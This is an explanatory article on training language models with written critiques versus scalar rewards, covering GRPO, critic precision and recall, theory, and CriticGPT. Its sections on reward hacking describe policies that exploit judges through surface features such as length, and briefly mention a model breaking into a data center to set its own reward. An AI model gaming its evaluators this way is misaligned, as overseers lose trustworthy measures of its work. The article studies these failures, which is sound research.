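# Written Critiques as Training Feedback for Language Models: Critic Accuracy, Learning Gains and Exploitation of Surface Features

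## Scores, written critiques and the systems that learn from them

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers improve it by giving it feedback on its outputs. The usual feedback is a scalar reward, a single number for each output. A written critique explains what is right or wrong in an output, and often how to fix it, so it can include much that a number leaves out. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a cake taster who wants more cherries but records only "4/5", so the baker never learns about the cherries. Several research groups have therefore built methods that use critiques to train or correct language models. Whether critiques also make a model less prone to tricks that raise its score without improving its work is a separate question.

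### One error, three pieces of feedback

A user asks for a Python function that returns the whole numbers from 1 to n, including n. The model writes this:

```
def count_to(n):
    return list(range(1, n))
```

In Python, `range` stops just before its second argument, so `count_to(5)` returns 1, 2, 3 and 4 but not 5. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. Replacing `n` with `n + 1` fixes it.

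Suppose the model receives a score of 0 because the function failed a test. The score is correct, but it would be the same if the function had crashed or counted backwards. An accurate critique might read: "`range` stops before its second argument, so n is missing. Use `n + 1`." A spurious critique reports a flaw that is absent or does not matter, such as "The list starts at 0. Raise the starting value by one." The list actually starts at 1, so a model that followed this advice would write `range(2, n)`, which returns 2, 3 and 4 for an input of 5 and wrongly drops the 1. A complaint that the function has no comments would also be spurious if the user only wanted it to work, though it would do less damage.

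The accurate critique and the one about the starting value both point to one spot in the code and propose a definite change. A reader who neither knows `range` nor runs the program cannot tell which is right. Accuracy also depends on the task. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show almost the same program for a task that excludes `n`. Their model wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback was "Don't include n."

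### The policy and its evaluators

The policy is the model that researchers are trying to improve. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a map from prompts to distributions over outputs. For the counting task, the policy might produce the correct program one time in four and the off-by-one version most of the rest of the time. Improving the policy means making the correct program more likely. The optimizer is the procedure that makes this change. Some optimizers adjust the model's weights, while others edit the prompt or the output instead.

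An evaluator is the person, program or other model that gives the feedback. A reward model is an evaluator trained on examples to return a number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built theirs by adding a score output to GPT-3 models and training them on pairs of answers with the better one labeled. An LLM judge is a general language model that needs no such training. A developer prompts it to grade an output, often against a list of criteria, and its verdicts can also serve as rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ask their judge the same question eight times and average the votes, so six votes out of eight for a solution give a reward of 0.75.

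For some tasks, a program can check the output by running unit tests on code or comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one. Researchers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes such rewards as cheap and high-quality where a checker exists. Stories and research plans have no checker. Even for code, the reward reflects only what the tests cover. The faulty `count_to`, for example, passes a test with an input of 0 because an empty list is then the right answer.

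A critic is a language model that writes critiques. The critic in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a program's strengths and weaknesses, suggests improvements, and then judges the program correct or incorrect. One model can be both judge and critic, but the skills differ. A judge that fails a faulty program because it looks too short has reached the right verdict, but a critique that gave this reason would be spurious.

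### Critiques and error messages

Programs also produce text. A test runner might report that `count_to` returned `[1, 2, 3, 4]` where the test expected `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. Hübotter and colleagues give a typical example from their coding environment, a division-by-zero error with the line number and the input that caused it. Such messages record what happened when the code ran, so they do not contain invented flaws as a critic's feedback can, though a badly written test can still fail a good program. They also describe only the symptom. The test runner's message does not show that the error comes from how `range` treats its second argument.

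*ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a system that trains a critic alongside a coding model. According to the paper, the signal from running code is reliable but carries little information, while feedback from models that merely play the critic's role is more informative but isn't based on actually running the code.

Xie and colleagues measured how much a model gains from interpreting test output before revising its code. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, their model solved 7.88% of problems at the first attempt. Revising with the raw test output raised this to 8.97%, and writing a critique based on that output before revising raised it to 11.76%. Revising from a critique written without any test output reached only 8.36%. The absolute gains are small, but most of the benefit came from combining the test output with an explanation of it. Song and colleagues point out that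 a deployed model can often run code and read the errors, whereas critiques from people usually exist only during training.

### From scores to updates

Many of the methods that learn from critiques build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, or measure themselves against it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a way to train a model from scores without a second large model that estimates how good an output will turn out to be. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, and an evaluator gives each a reward. The optimizer then compares each reward with the average of the group. In its simplest form the difference is the output's advantage:

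A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

Here r_i is the reward of output i and G is the number of outputs in the group. The optimizer makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If one of four attempts at the counting task is correct and the other three have the off-by-one error, a unit test gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 gives the correct program an advantage of 0.75 and each faulty one an advantage of −0.25. Every token of a faulty program receives the same −0.25, including those in the correct parts.

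The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.433, which turns the advantages into 1.73 and −0.58. Some later variants drop this division. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the choice changes how much weight prompts of different difficulty get, but not which outputs within a group gain and which lose.

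If all four programs fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. Bay and Yearick give the probability that all G programs in a group succeed or all fail as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's success probability. With a 10% success rate and groups of four, this happens in about two groups in three. A critique of any one of the failed programs could still contain the correction.

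### When the score and the work come apart

Now suppose an LLM judge replaces the unit test and gives higher scores when there is more explanation around the code. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Program | Unit test | Advantage from test | Judge's score | Advantage from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1 | +0.75 | 7 | +1 |
| Off by one, short | 0 | −0.25 | 5 | −1 |
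| Off by one, with long comments and a usage guide | 0 | −0.25 | 8 | +2 |
| Off by one, short, unclear names | 0 | −0.25 | 4 | −2 |

The judge's scores average 6. A policy that trains on them receives its strongest encouragement for the long program that does not work.

In this example, the judge's score is the proxy reward, the imperfect reward that training uses in place of the desired quality. The unit test is the gold measure, a more trusted, independent check that is not used in training. Length is a surface feature, a property that can sway an evaluator without making the output better. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. They attribute it partly to human raters, who tend to mistake long answers for thorough ones. Surface features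 also vary by field. For legal text, *Better Call Reward* (2026) lists case citations, Latin terms and wordiness.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. Definitions vary in strictness. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal one, in which optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) likewise counts only behavior that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, objects that an exploit can also leave quality unchanged, or exist before any training. This wider sense fits surface features better, since adding long comments to a broken function can raise its score without making the code worse.

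Over-optimization is the narrower term, for the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while the gold measure falls. Researchers had often seen this effect before Gao and colleagues set out to measure it carefully. They needed a gold measure they could consult thousands of times, and human labels were too expensive, so they used one large reward model as the gold measure and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of at most 4 billion.

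Outside such a simulation, researchers can't set the ground truth themselves, so they settle for a stronger evaluator. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks its training judge against three frontier models from different developers and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. This guards against the quirks of any one model but would miss an error that all three share.

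A flawed score does not always lead to hacking. Wahi notes that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward scores every output wrongly but still ranks them all correctly. In GRPO the constant cancels, because it raises the group's mean by the same amount. An error matters when it changes which outputs rank higher and the policy produces outputs that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use the second condition to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. A trend toward longer outputs is not always a sign of hacking either. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) finds a length bias in GRPO's formula, which divides by the length of each output, so the optimizer can contribute to longer answers even when the evaluator makes no errors. Diagnosing hacking therefore also requires the gold measure.

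### Where a critique enters

A critique can guide a revision, supervise a reward model or inform a judge. A spurious critique can therefore harm the revision, the reward model or the judge's decision, depending on where it is used.

In a revision, the policy or a separate editor model reads the original output with the critique and writes a new version. In the `count_to` example, the accurate critique leads to `n + 1` and the spurious one to `range(2, n)`. The revised text may be all that the user wants, but it can also be used for training. Song and colleagues train the policy to give the revised answer directly, without seeing the critique. Hübotter and colleagues have the model reread its first attempt with the feedback in context and raise or lower the probability of each token accordingly, without writing a new draft.

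Ye and Benton use critiques to train the reward model instead. A strong model, standing in for a human expert, writes detailed assessments of short stories or research plans, and a weaker model learns from them to grade as the expert does. The weaker model's scores then serve as the reward in ordinary GRPO training, so the policy never sees a critique. A spurious critique can do wider damage here than in a single revision. If the grader learns from it that uncommented code is faulty, it will wrongly mark down every later program that lacks comments.

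In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the policy writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and the judge reads both before voting. In the invented table above, an accurate critique could lower the long faulty program's score from 8 to 3, because the critique would identify the missing 5. A persuasive but spurious critique could equally lower the correct program's score. The policy again receives only a number, though the judge bases it on more information.

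### Faster learning and less exploitation

The claim that critiques speed up learning needs a separate test from the claim that they make the evaluator harder to exploit. If the first is true, the policy reaches a given level on the gold measure with fewer outputs or fewer expert judgments. If the second is true, the gold measure keeps rising with the proxy reward.

Written critiques could speed up learning without making the judge harder to exploit. If a judge overrates long explanations and the critic shares that bias, the critic might respond to a faulty program with "add comments and a usage guide." GRPO can find that trick only through sampling, but a policy that reads the critique is told it directly and may exploit the judge sooner than it would with scores alone. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) illustrates that text does not rule out such tricks, using the example of an optimizer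 that rewrote a prompt to fill every answer with keywords the judge scored highly. On programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues' method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generated outputs, which is good evidence of faster learning. But tests graded those programs, so the result doesn't show whether a judge would have been harder to fool.

A critic that informs the judge can stop a bad program from earning a high score without necessarily speeding up learning, because the policy still learns from one number per output. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one, but the policy took longer to reach its best accuracy. Part of the delay came from the set-up, since they cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and spent half of each training batch on the critic's role.

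The performance gap recovered, a common summary figure, is the share of the distance between a baseline and the best attainable result that a method closes. If the baseline scores 40, the best attainable result is 60 and the method reaches 55, the method has recovered 75% of the gap. This figure does not show whether the method learned more from each output or trained for longer before over-optimization set in. Telling these apart requires tracking the gold measure throughout training, against both the amount of feedback used and the proxy reward.

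## Why a critique could teach more than a score

The argument that critiques speed up learning starts with how little information comparisons and scores carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An evaluator who picks the better of two outputs gives the optimizer at most one bit, and less when the choice was easy to predict. A unit test that a policy passes one time in ten yields about 0.47 bits per attempt on average, and a score on a ten-point scale yields at most 3.3. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) turned to written feedback because comparisons convey only limited information about what people want.

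Rewards supply little information in total, even over a long training run. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, considers a run of reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit, the run supplies 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. In supervised learning, a model learns to predict a given text and draws information from every token, so an example of a thousand tokens can supply about a thousand times as much information as one reward.

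A critique can also locate an error, name its cause and propose a fix, as the accurate one for `count_to` did. A separate score for each line would at best show where the error is. Stanford AI Lab makes the same point about rewards for intermediate steps. It also argues that an evaluator who has scored an output has already worked out what is wrong with it, so writing the reasons down takes little extra effort, especially compared with the 5 to 30 minutes a research agent needs to produce each output. This is plausible for an expert who studies the work closely, but less so for a judge that scores on general impression, because it would have to come up with its reasons after scoring.

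### A search over ten choices

Suppose a program depends on ten yes-or-no design choices, such as whether a list includes its last number and whether it runs in ascending order. Only one of the 1,024 combinations is right, and the learner starts from a random one. The table shows how many attempts the learner takes to produce the right combination.

| Feedback after each attempt | Information at the start | Attempts on average | Attempts at most |
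|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0.01 bits | 512.5 | 1,024 |
| Better or worse than the best so far | 1 bit | 10 | 11 |
| The first wrong choice | 2 bits | 6 | 11 |
| Every wrong choice | 10 bits | 2 | 2 |

A learner that receives only pass or fail has to try combinations until one passes. With comparisons, it can change one choice at a time and keep each change that helps. A score that counts the right choices allows the same method, though a cleverer learner could use the count to need fewer attempts. A critique that identifies the first wrong choice also gives the fix, because each choice has only two options. A random start has five wrong choices on average, so a learner with such critiques needs about six attempts.

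The largest saving in the table, from about 512 attempts to 10, comes from replacing a verdict on the whole program with a comparison that detects partial progress, which requires no written feedback. Critiques then reduce the 10 attempts to 6 or 2. They therefore help most when the only alternative is a pass-or-fail reward that is almost always a fail. They would also help more if some choices worked only in combination, because a search that changes one choice at a time could then get stuck.

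Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyze a learner that must find a hidden solution of L steps, each with S possible forms. They measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the reward of each new attempt is still uncertain given the earlier feedback. This dimension grows as S^L if the feedback shows only whether all the steps are correct, as S × L if it gives the position of the first mistake, and as L if it also corrects that mistake. With ten steps and four options for each, these formulas give about a million, 40 and 10, leaving out constant factors, so most of the reduction comes from locating the mistake.

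The result assumes that the learner can tell when feedback contradicts a hypothesis about the task, and that the true hypothesis fits the feedback at least as well, on average, as any other. The feedback can contain occasional errors, but not errors that consistently favor a false hypothesis. Random text makes the dimension infinite. Xu and colleagues also prove that feedback is no harder to learn from than reward, by this measure, if it distinguishes all the hypotheses that differ in reward. A critique that discussed only the program's comments would not meet that condition. Their experiments with Battleship and Minesweeper compare different ways of using language feedback, so the case for text over scores depends on the proofs.

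### Search with and without a direction

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, describe a system in which a language model edits a text in light of past critiques and keeps the new version if an evaluator prefers it. To explain why this might work, their appendix replaces the text with a point z in a space of d dimensions and its quality with a smooth function r(z). The gradient of r at a point is the direction in which quality rises fastest. Each critique supplies a direction v, and the editor takes a step of size η along it:

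z_(t+1) = z_t + η v_t

The proof makes two assumptions about quality. The slope must not change too abruptly, which a constant L limits, and it must be steep wherever quality is far below the best, which a constant μ guarantees. The second assumption, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, rules out minor peaks where the search could get stuck. As for the critiques, their average direction must be the gradient multiplied by some positive number α, and the variance of their errors must be at most σ² times the squared length of the gradient. With a suitable step size, the expected distance from the best quality then shrinks at every step by at least the factor

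1 − μα² / (L(α² + σ²))

The formula for this factor does not include the number of dimensions. If L/μ is 10, α is 1 and σ² is 3, the factor is 0.975, and the remaining gap halves about every 27 steps whether the space has 20 dimensions or 20,000.

The appendix contrasts this with two searches that have no direction. Best-of-N sampling draws N random points and keeps the best, and in d dimensions its expected gap shrinks only as N^(−2/d). In 20 dimensions, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many samples. Grid search, which tries points at regular intervals, also needs exponentially more points as the dimension grows.

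Neither of these searches uses earlier results to decide where to look next. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) analyzes a method that does, using only better-or-worse answers. It moves along one coordinate at a time, much as the learner did with the ten choices. If each answer is correct with a fixed probability above one half, the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. If answers become less reliable as the two options get closer in quality, the number grows at most with about the cube of the dimension. The proofs cover bowl-shaped functions, and the function in Lee and colleagues' lower bounds is an upside-down version of one. The exponential gap is therefore between critiques and blind sampling, not between critiques and comparisons in general, although the main text of *Feedback Descent* applies it to all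 preference-based methods.

Directions still have a smaller advantage over scores. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that, for convex functions in general, the number of exact scores a deterministic method needs grows nearly with the square of the dimension. Jamieson and colleagues show that with noisy scores, the error after T evaluations can fall no faster than 1/√T. Noisy gradients achieve 1/T, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many gradients but a hundred times as many scores. Comparisons achieve the same 1/√T rate as noisy scores even though each comparison carries less information, so having a direction matters more here than having a more finely graded score.

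A critique may not resemble a full gradient. Lee and colleagues show that if each query reveals only one randomly chosen coordinate of the gradient, the number of queries needed again rises in proportion to the dimension. A critique that raises one flaw at a time is closer to this case, though a good critic would pick the worst flaw instead of a random one. The assumption about the critic's errors is also hard to meet. The gradient shrinks as the output nears the best quality, so the errors must shrink too, just when the remaining flaws are likely to be hardest to describe. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that critiques sometimes contradict each other and call their results "motivation rather than rigorous guarantees" for work on text.

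### Success with few bits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on people's comparisons, has produced results from very little information. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 bits of human judgment. Thinking Machines found that, in reinforcement learning, training a tiny set of weights added to a language model worked as well as training all of the model's weights. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning gives a model little information to store.

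*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests that reinforcement learning works because the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task. Predicting the next token supplies far more bits, but most are irrelevant to whether the task succeeds. The essay notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and that training a model to imitate its own successful outputs usually works less well despite using much more information. The same reasoning implies that a few bits suffice only when the base model is already close to the desired behavior, and could not teach a model a language from scratch.

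The usefulness of feedback therefore depends on how much information it gives about the right change, not on its length. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) expresses this as the mutual information between what the learner has seen and the best action, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The paper posits, without proving, that critiques greatly increase this mutual information. In its experiments, training with critiques converged in less than half the steps, which is consistent with the claim, but the experiments did not measure the mutual information itself.

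An accurate critique is mostly about the task, so the essay's objection applies less to it than to ordinary text prediction. The objection applies more strongly to a policy that learns by copying whole revisions. For `count_to`, the useful change is two characters and a space or two, but the policy also learns to predict every other token of the corrected program.

### The 2023 safety argument

*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Korbak and Perez, 2023) argues that critiques could make training safer as well as more efficient. In the paper's method, a language model writes several revisions in response to a critique, an evaluator selects one, and the model is trained to imitate it.

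Advocates of critiques argue, in part, that critiques can give feedback on the process. A reward for the final result doesn't identify which actions produced it, and it reinforces any route to a high reward. A critique can address a single step in a chain of reasoning, and the revision then gives the model a specific text to copy. Critiques also guide exploration by suggesting what to try next.

The authors emphasize imitation. Maximizing a learned reward by any means can lead a model to repeat users' opinions back to them or, in their extreme example, to break into a data center and set its own reward. A model that imitates approved revisions has no reward to maximize. The authors call this only a possible safety benefit because researchers still disagree about whether imitation is safer than reinforcement learning. They also warn that their method may be unreliable if people cannot evaluate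 the outputs well enough.

The post also points out that approval can be ambiguous. An agent that runs to the right, reaches a goal and wins a person's approval can't tell whether the person liked the goal or the direction. A sentence of explanation would settle it. The authors first linked this problem to goal misspecification, in which the reward itself favors the wrong behavior. After a reader's comment, they corrected the post, agreeing that the research they cited was about goal misgeneralization, in which the rewards are right but the policy learns a different goal that fits them equally well.

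After this correction, the example supports a narrower claim, because reward hacking exploits an evaluator's errors and the person watching the runner made none. An explanation can help a policy choose between two interpretations of a correct reward, but it doesn't fix a judge that scores long programs above working ones. The argument that critiques reduce reward hacking therefore has to rest on process feedback, guided exploration and imitation.

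### The limits of the critic's knowledge

A critique cannot supply knowledge that its author lacks. In an early experiment, human evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. The same people would have praised the grip in written feedback. Similarly, asking for more detail will not help if a critic doesn't know where `range` stops.

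The best reply is that a critic can be useful without knowing the whole solution. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) finds evidence that on some tasks models learn to check answers more easily than to produce them. That finding concerns verdicts, not explanations, but recognizing where an answer goes wrong may be easier than correcting it, and in Xu and colleagues' example the location alone is enough to avoid the exponential scaling. A critic can also draw on outside evidence. In Stanford AI Lab's drug-design example, chemistry software reports that a molecule has no basic amine, a chemical group that would help it bind to the target protein. A model could not reliably infer that from a docking score. The reply is weaker when a model critiques its own work without tools, because the critique then contains only information the model could already have used.

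### Longer critiques and more errors

More detail also gives a critic more opportunities to be wrong. Suppose a critic gives a verdict on each of the ten design choices and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. All ten verdicts are correct in only 35% of critiques. Even so, following a critique leaves one wrong choice on average, compared with five in a random start, so the critique is still very useful. If the verdicts are right half the time, an equally long critique carries no information. At 40% accuracy, following it leaves six wrong choices on average, which is worse than the random start.

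If the critic's mistakes are independent from one critique to the next, a majority vote over three critiques raises the accuracy of each verdict from 90% to 97%, and the chance that ten verdicts are all correct from 35% to 75%. Voting doesn't correct a mistake the critic makes every time, such as always asking for more comments, and neither of the theoretical results accounts for this kind of bias.

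A detailed critique that does not fit the output can be worse than no feedback. When Lee and colleagues shuffled critiques between molecules, their system did slightly worse on average than sampling with no feedback. A model may also ignore a bad critique when it revises. Scheurer, Korbak and Perez report that the language model InstructGPT often wrote irrelevant or incorrect feedback on code, such as "Great job!", yet often revised the code correctly anyway. A successful revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique was accurate.

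A reader can check a critique's claims one by one. Anyone can run `count_to` and see that the list does not start at 0, whereas a score of 5 that should have been 7 contains no claim to test. An optimizer can also limit the damage from a wrong critique to one wasted attempt by keeping the old version unless the new one is better. This works only if the comparison between versions is reliable, so the optimizer again depends on a score.

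### A score that selects the winner

Lee and colleagues' system and the 2023 method both use an evaluator to choose between versions. For summaries, the 2023 method uses a language model to pick the revision that best incorporates the critique. A reader of the post asked whether optimizing heavily for that criterion would fail in the same way as optimizing heavily for a reward.

A policy trained only to imitate approved revisions could still learn to exploit the evaluator. Suppose one revision in a thousand contains a trick that the evaluator always prefers, the evaluator selects one of every five revisions, and the policy learns to reproduce the selected ones exactly. The trick then appears in 0.5% of revisions after one round, 12% after three, 46% after four and 96% after five. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives a formal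 reason to expect this, showing that training on selected examples maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. Imitating examples selected by reward therefore still pushes the policy toward higher reward.

Developers also have a reason to keep using scores. Scheurer, Korbak and Perez found that using a reward model to choose the best of 64 outputs worked better than one round of their method, and that combining the two worked better than either alone.

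The best reply is that imitation limits how fast selection pressure builds, and that critiques can change which revisions the judge chooses from. Selecting from five candidates cannot make any output more than five times as likely in one round, which gives developers time to check the results against a gold measure before the next round. For code, they can select with unit tests instead of a judge. If a critique points out that a usage guide does not restore the missing 5, fewer revisions will contain a guide for the judge to reward. This requires a critic that does not share the judge's preference for long explanations.

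## Judging a critique's accuracy and training on known flaws

A critique can give the right verdict but list flaws that do not exist. It can also list only real flaws but omit the most serious one, or identify that flaw but explain it incorrectly, which leads the reader to the wrong fix. Researchers measure these failures separately by comparing the critique with a reference, usually a list of the output's actual flaws.

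### Ten programs and one critic

Suppose a critic reviews ten attempts at `count_to`, the function that should return the whole numbers from 1 to n. Six of the attempts each have one flaw that breaks the function, and the other four work.

| Program | Actual flaw | Critic's verdict | Flaws reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Omits n | Faulty | Omits n |
| 2 | Starts at 0 | Faulty | Starts at 0; runs backwards |
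| 3 | Crashes if n is 0 | Faulty | Crashes if n is 0 |
| 4 | Omits n | Faulty | Starts at 0 |
| 5 | Omits n | Faulty | Omits n, because `list` drops the last item |
| 6 | Skips even numbers | Correct | None |
| 7, 8 and 9 | None | Correct | None |
| 10 | None | Faulty | No comments; unclear names |

The critic gives the right verdict on eight of the ten programs, an accuracy of 80%. It reports eight flaws, and four of them, in programs 1, 2, 3 and 5, are real and important. Its precision, the share of reported flaws that are real and important, is therefore 50%. Its recall, the share of actual flaws that it reports, is four out of six, or 67%. The critiques of programs 2, 4 and 10 each contain at least one spurious claim, so the rate of spurious critiques is 30%.

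The critic gives bad reasons for two of its eight correct verdicts. It correctly judges program 4 faulty, but wrongly attributes the fault to starting at 0. For program 5, it reports the real flaw but blames the wrong part of the code, so a programmer who followed the explanation would remove `list` and n would still be missing. Only the critiques of programs 1 and 3 are safe to follow in full. A programmer who acted on everything in the critique of program 2 would also reverse a list that was already in the right order.

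A critic can raise its recall by reporting more. If it listed all four kinds of flaw in the table for every program, it would report 40 flaws and catch all six real ones. Recall would be 100% and precision 15%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The critic in the table has an F1 score of 0.57, and the one that lists everything has 0.26.

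### Flaws a model detects but does not state

Researchers can know an output's flaws by planting them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* to test an early set of critics at OpenAI. Their models learned from human examples to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. One text in their data describes a quiet king and reveals only at the end that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary set the story in a medieval kingdom and was criticized for not mentioning the video game.

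The researchers asked people to list the flaws in summaries, and gave some of them eight model-written critiques to draw on. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws, but they might have accepted bad suggestions. To test for this, the researchers had other people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers of the misleading summaries also checked everything else the reviewers reported, and judged 71% of it valid when reviewers had critiques and 73% when they didn't. The critiques therefore raised recall and barely lowered precision, partly because the reviewers chose which suggestions to use. On their own, the model's critiques were helpful less often than human ones.

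The same models had also learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary contained a flaw, so Saunders and colleagues could compare the flaws a model detects with the flaws it describes in critiques. Suppose a model writes two summaries of a story. In one method, if its yes-or-no answers put the chance of a flaw at 90% for the first summary and 20% for the second, it picks the second. In the other method, the model writes a critique of each summary, a person rates how serious a flaw each critique has shown, and the summary with the less serious flaw is chosen. If the model could describe every flaw it detects, the two methods should pick about equally good summaries.

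Choosing summaries by the yes-or-no answers gave better results than choosing them by the critiques, and the gap showed no sign of closing in larger models. The researchers also ran tasks such as six-digit addition, where a program can check both the answer and the critique, and found no consistent trend there either. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not express in critiques. If so, a judge's score can reflect something its critique leaves out, which weakens the assumption that a critique always contains more than the score.

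The measurement relies on people's judgments of which summaries were better and which critiques were valid, and the hidden-flaw experiment shows how much people miss. A model might also recognize a poor summary by general signs, such as vague wording, without detecting a specific flaw it could state.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family trained to critique computer code. Given a question and an answer, CriticGPT quotes passages from the answer and writes a comment on what is wrong with each.

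Training such a critic on ordinary code is difficult because the people rating its critiques may be unable to check an obscure claim, and may not notice a serious bug that the critique missed. Many programs also have no serious bug to find. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors could consult an existing critic and were told to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. The descriptions were then used to check whether a critique had found the inserted bug.

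Next, the contractors compared three model-written critiques with the description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it reported the inserted bug, whether it missed any serious problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ranking, then used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The critic is therefore also trained on a proxy reward, and it could learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

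Critics trained only on unmodified code, without inserted bugs, did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to automated evaluations by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that raters disagreed more without a known bug to refer to, which made the reward model worse.

### Searching for longer critiques

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs and also contained more invented ones. To control this balance without retraining, they used a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. The procedure inserts the mark that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. It samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward model scores, and opens another quotation in each. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the procedure selects the one with the highest value of

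S + w × h

Here S is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages and w is a weight the researchers choose. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With w at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. With w at 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one ranks higher. The standard version of CriticGPT makes four comments on average. The researchers do not know which balance would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each setting.

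### Critics, people and teams

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes on each program and could run the code. On programs with inserted bugs, raters who did not know the source of each critique preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference mostly to the humans writing shorter reviews, and less to their being unfamiliar with particular Python libraries and the bugs being difficult.

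The table shows results for bugs that ChatGPT itself had made and a contractor had already caught. In the team condition, a person started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious flaws | Nitpicks and invented flaws | Preferred to a person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between | 60% |
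| CriticGPT alone | High | Most | 63% |

Teams of a person and CriticGPT kept most of the critic's coverage and removed some of its spurious claims, mainly because people deleted comments far more often than they added them. At the same level of coverage, the teams made fewer spurious claims than the critic alone did at any search setting. CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as quite high.

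A single critique often mixes real flaws with unwarranted complaints. One task asked for a function that opens files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked only whether the path began with that name, so a file in `/safedir2` would also have passed. CriticGPT caught this security flaw, but it also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else.

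The researchers also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. Contractors then reviewed the answers it flagged, with its critiques in view, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave comparably low ratings 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates how much critiques help people judge answers, because the 24% covers only flagged answers and a persuasive critique can lead people to mark down a good answer.

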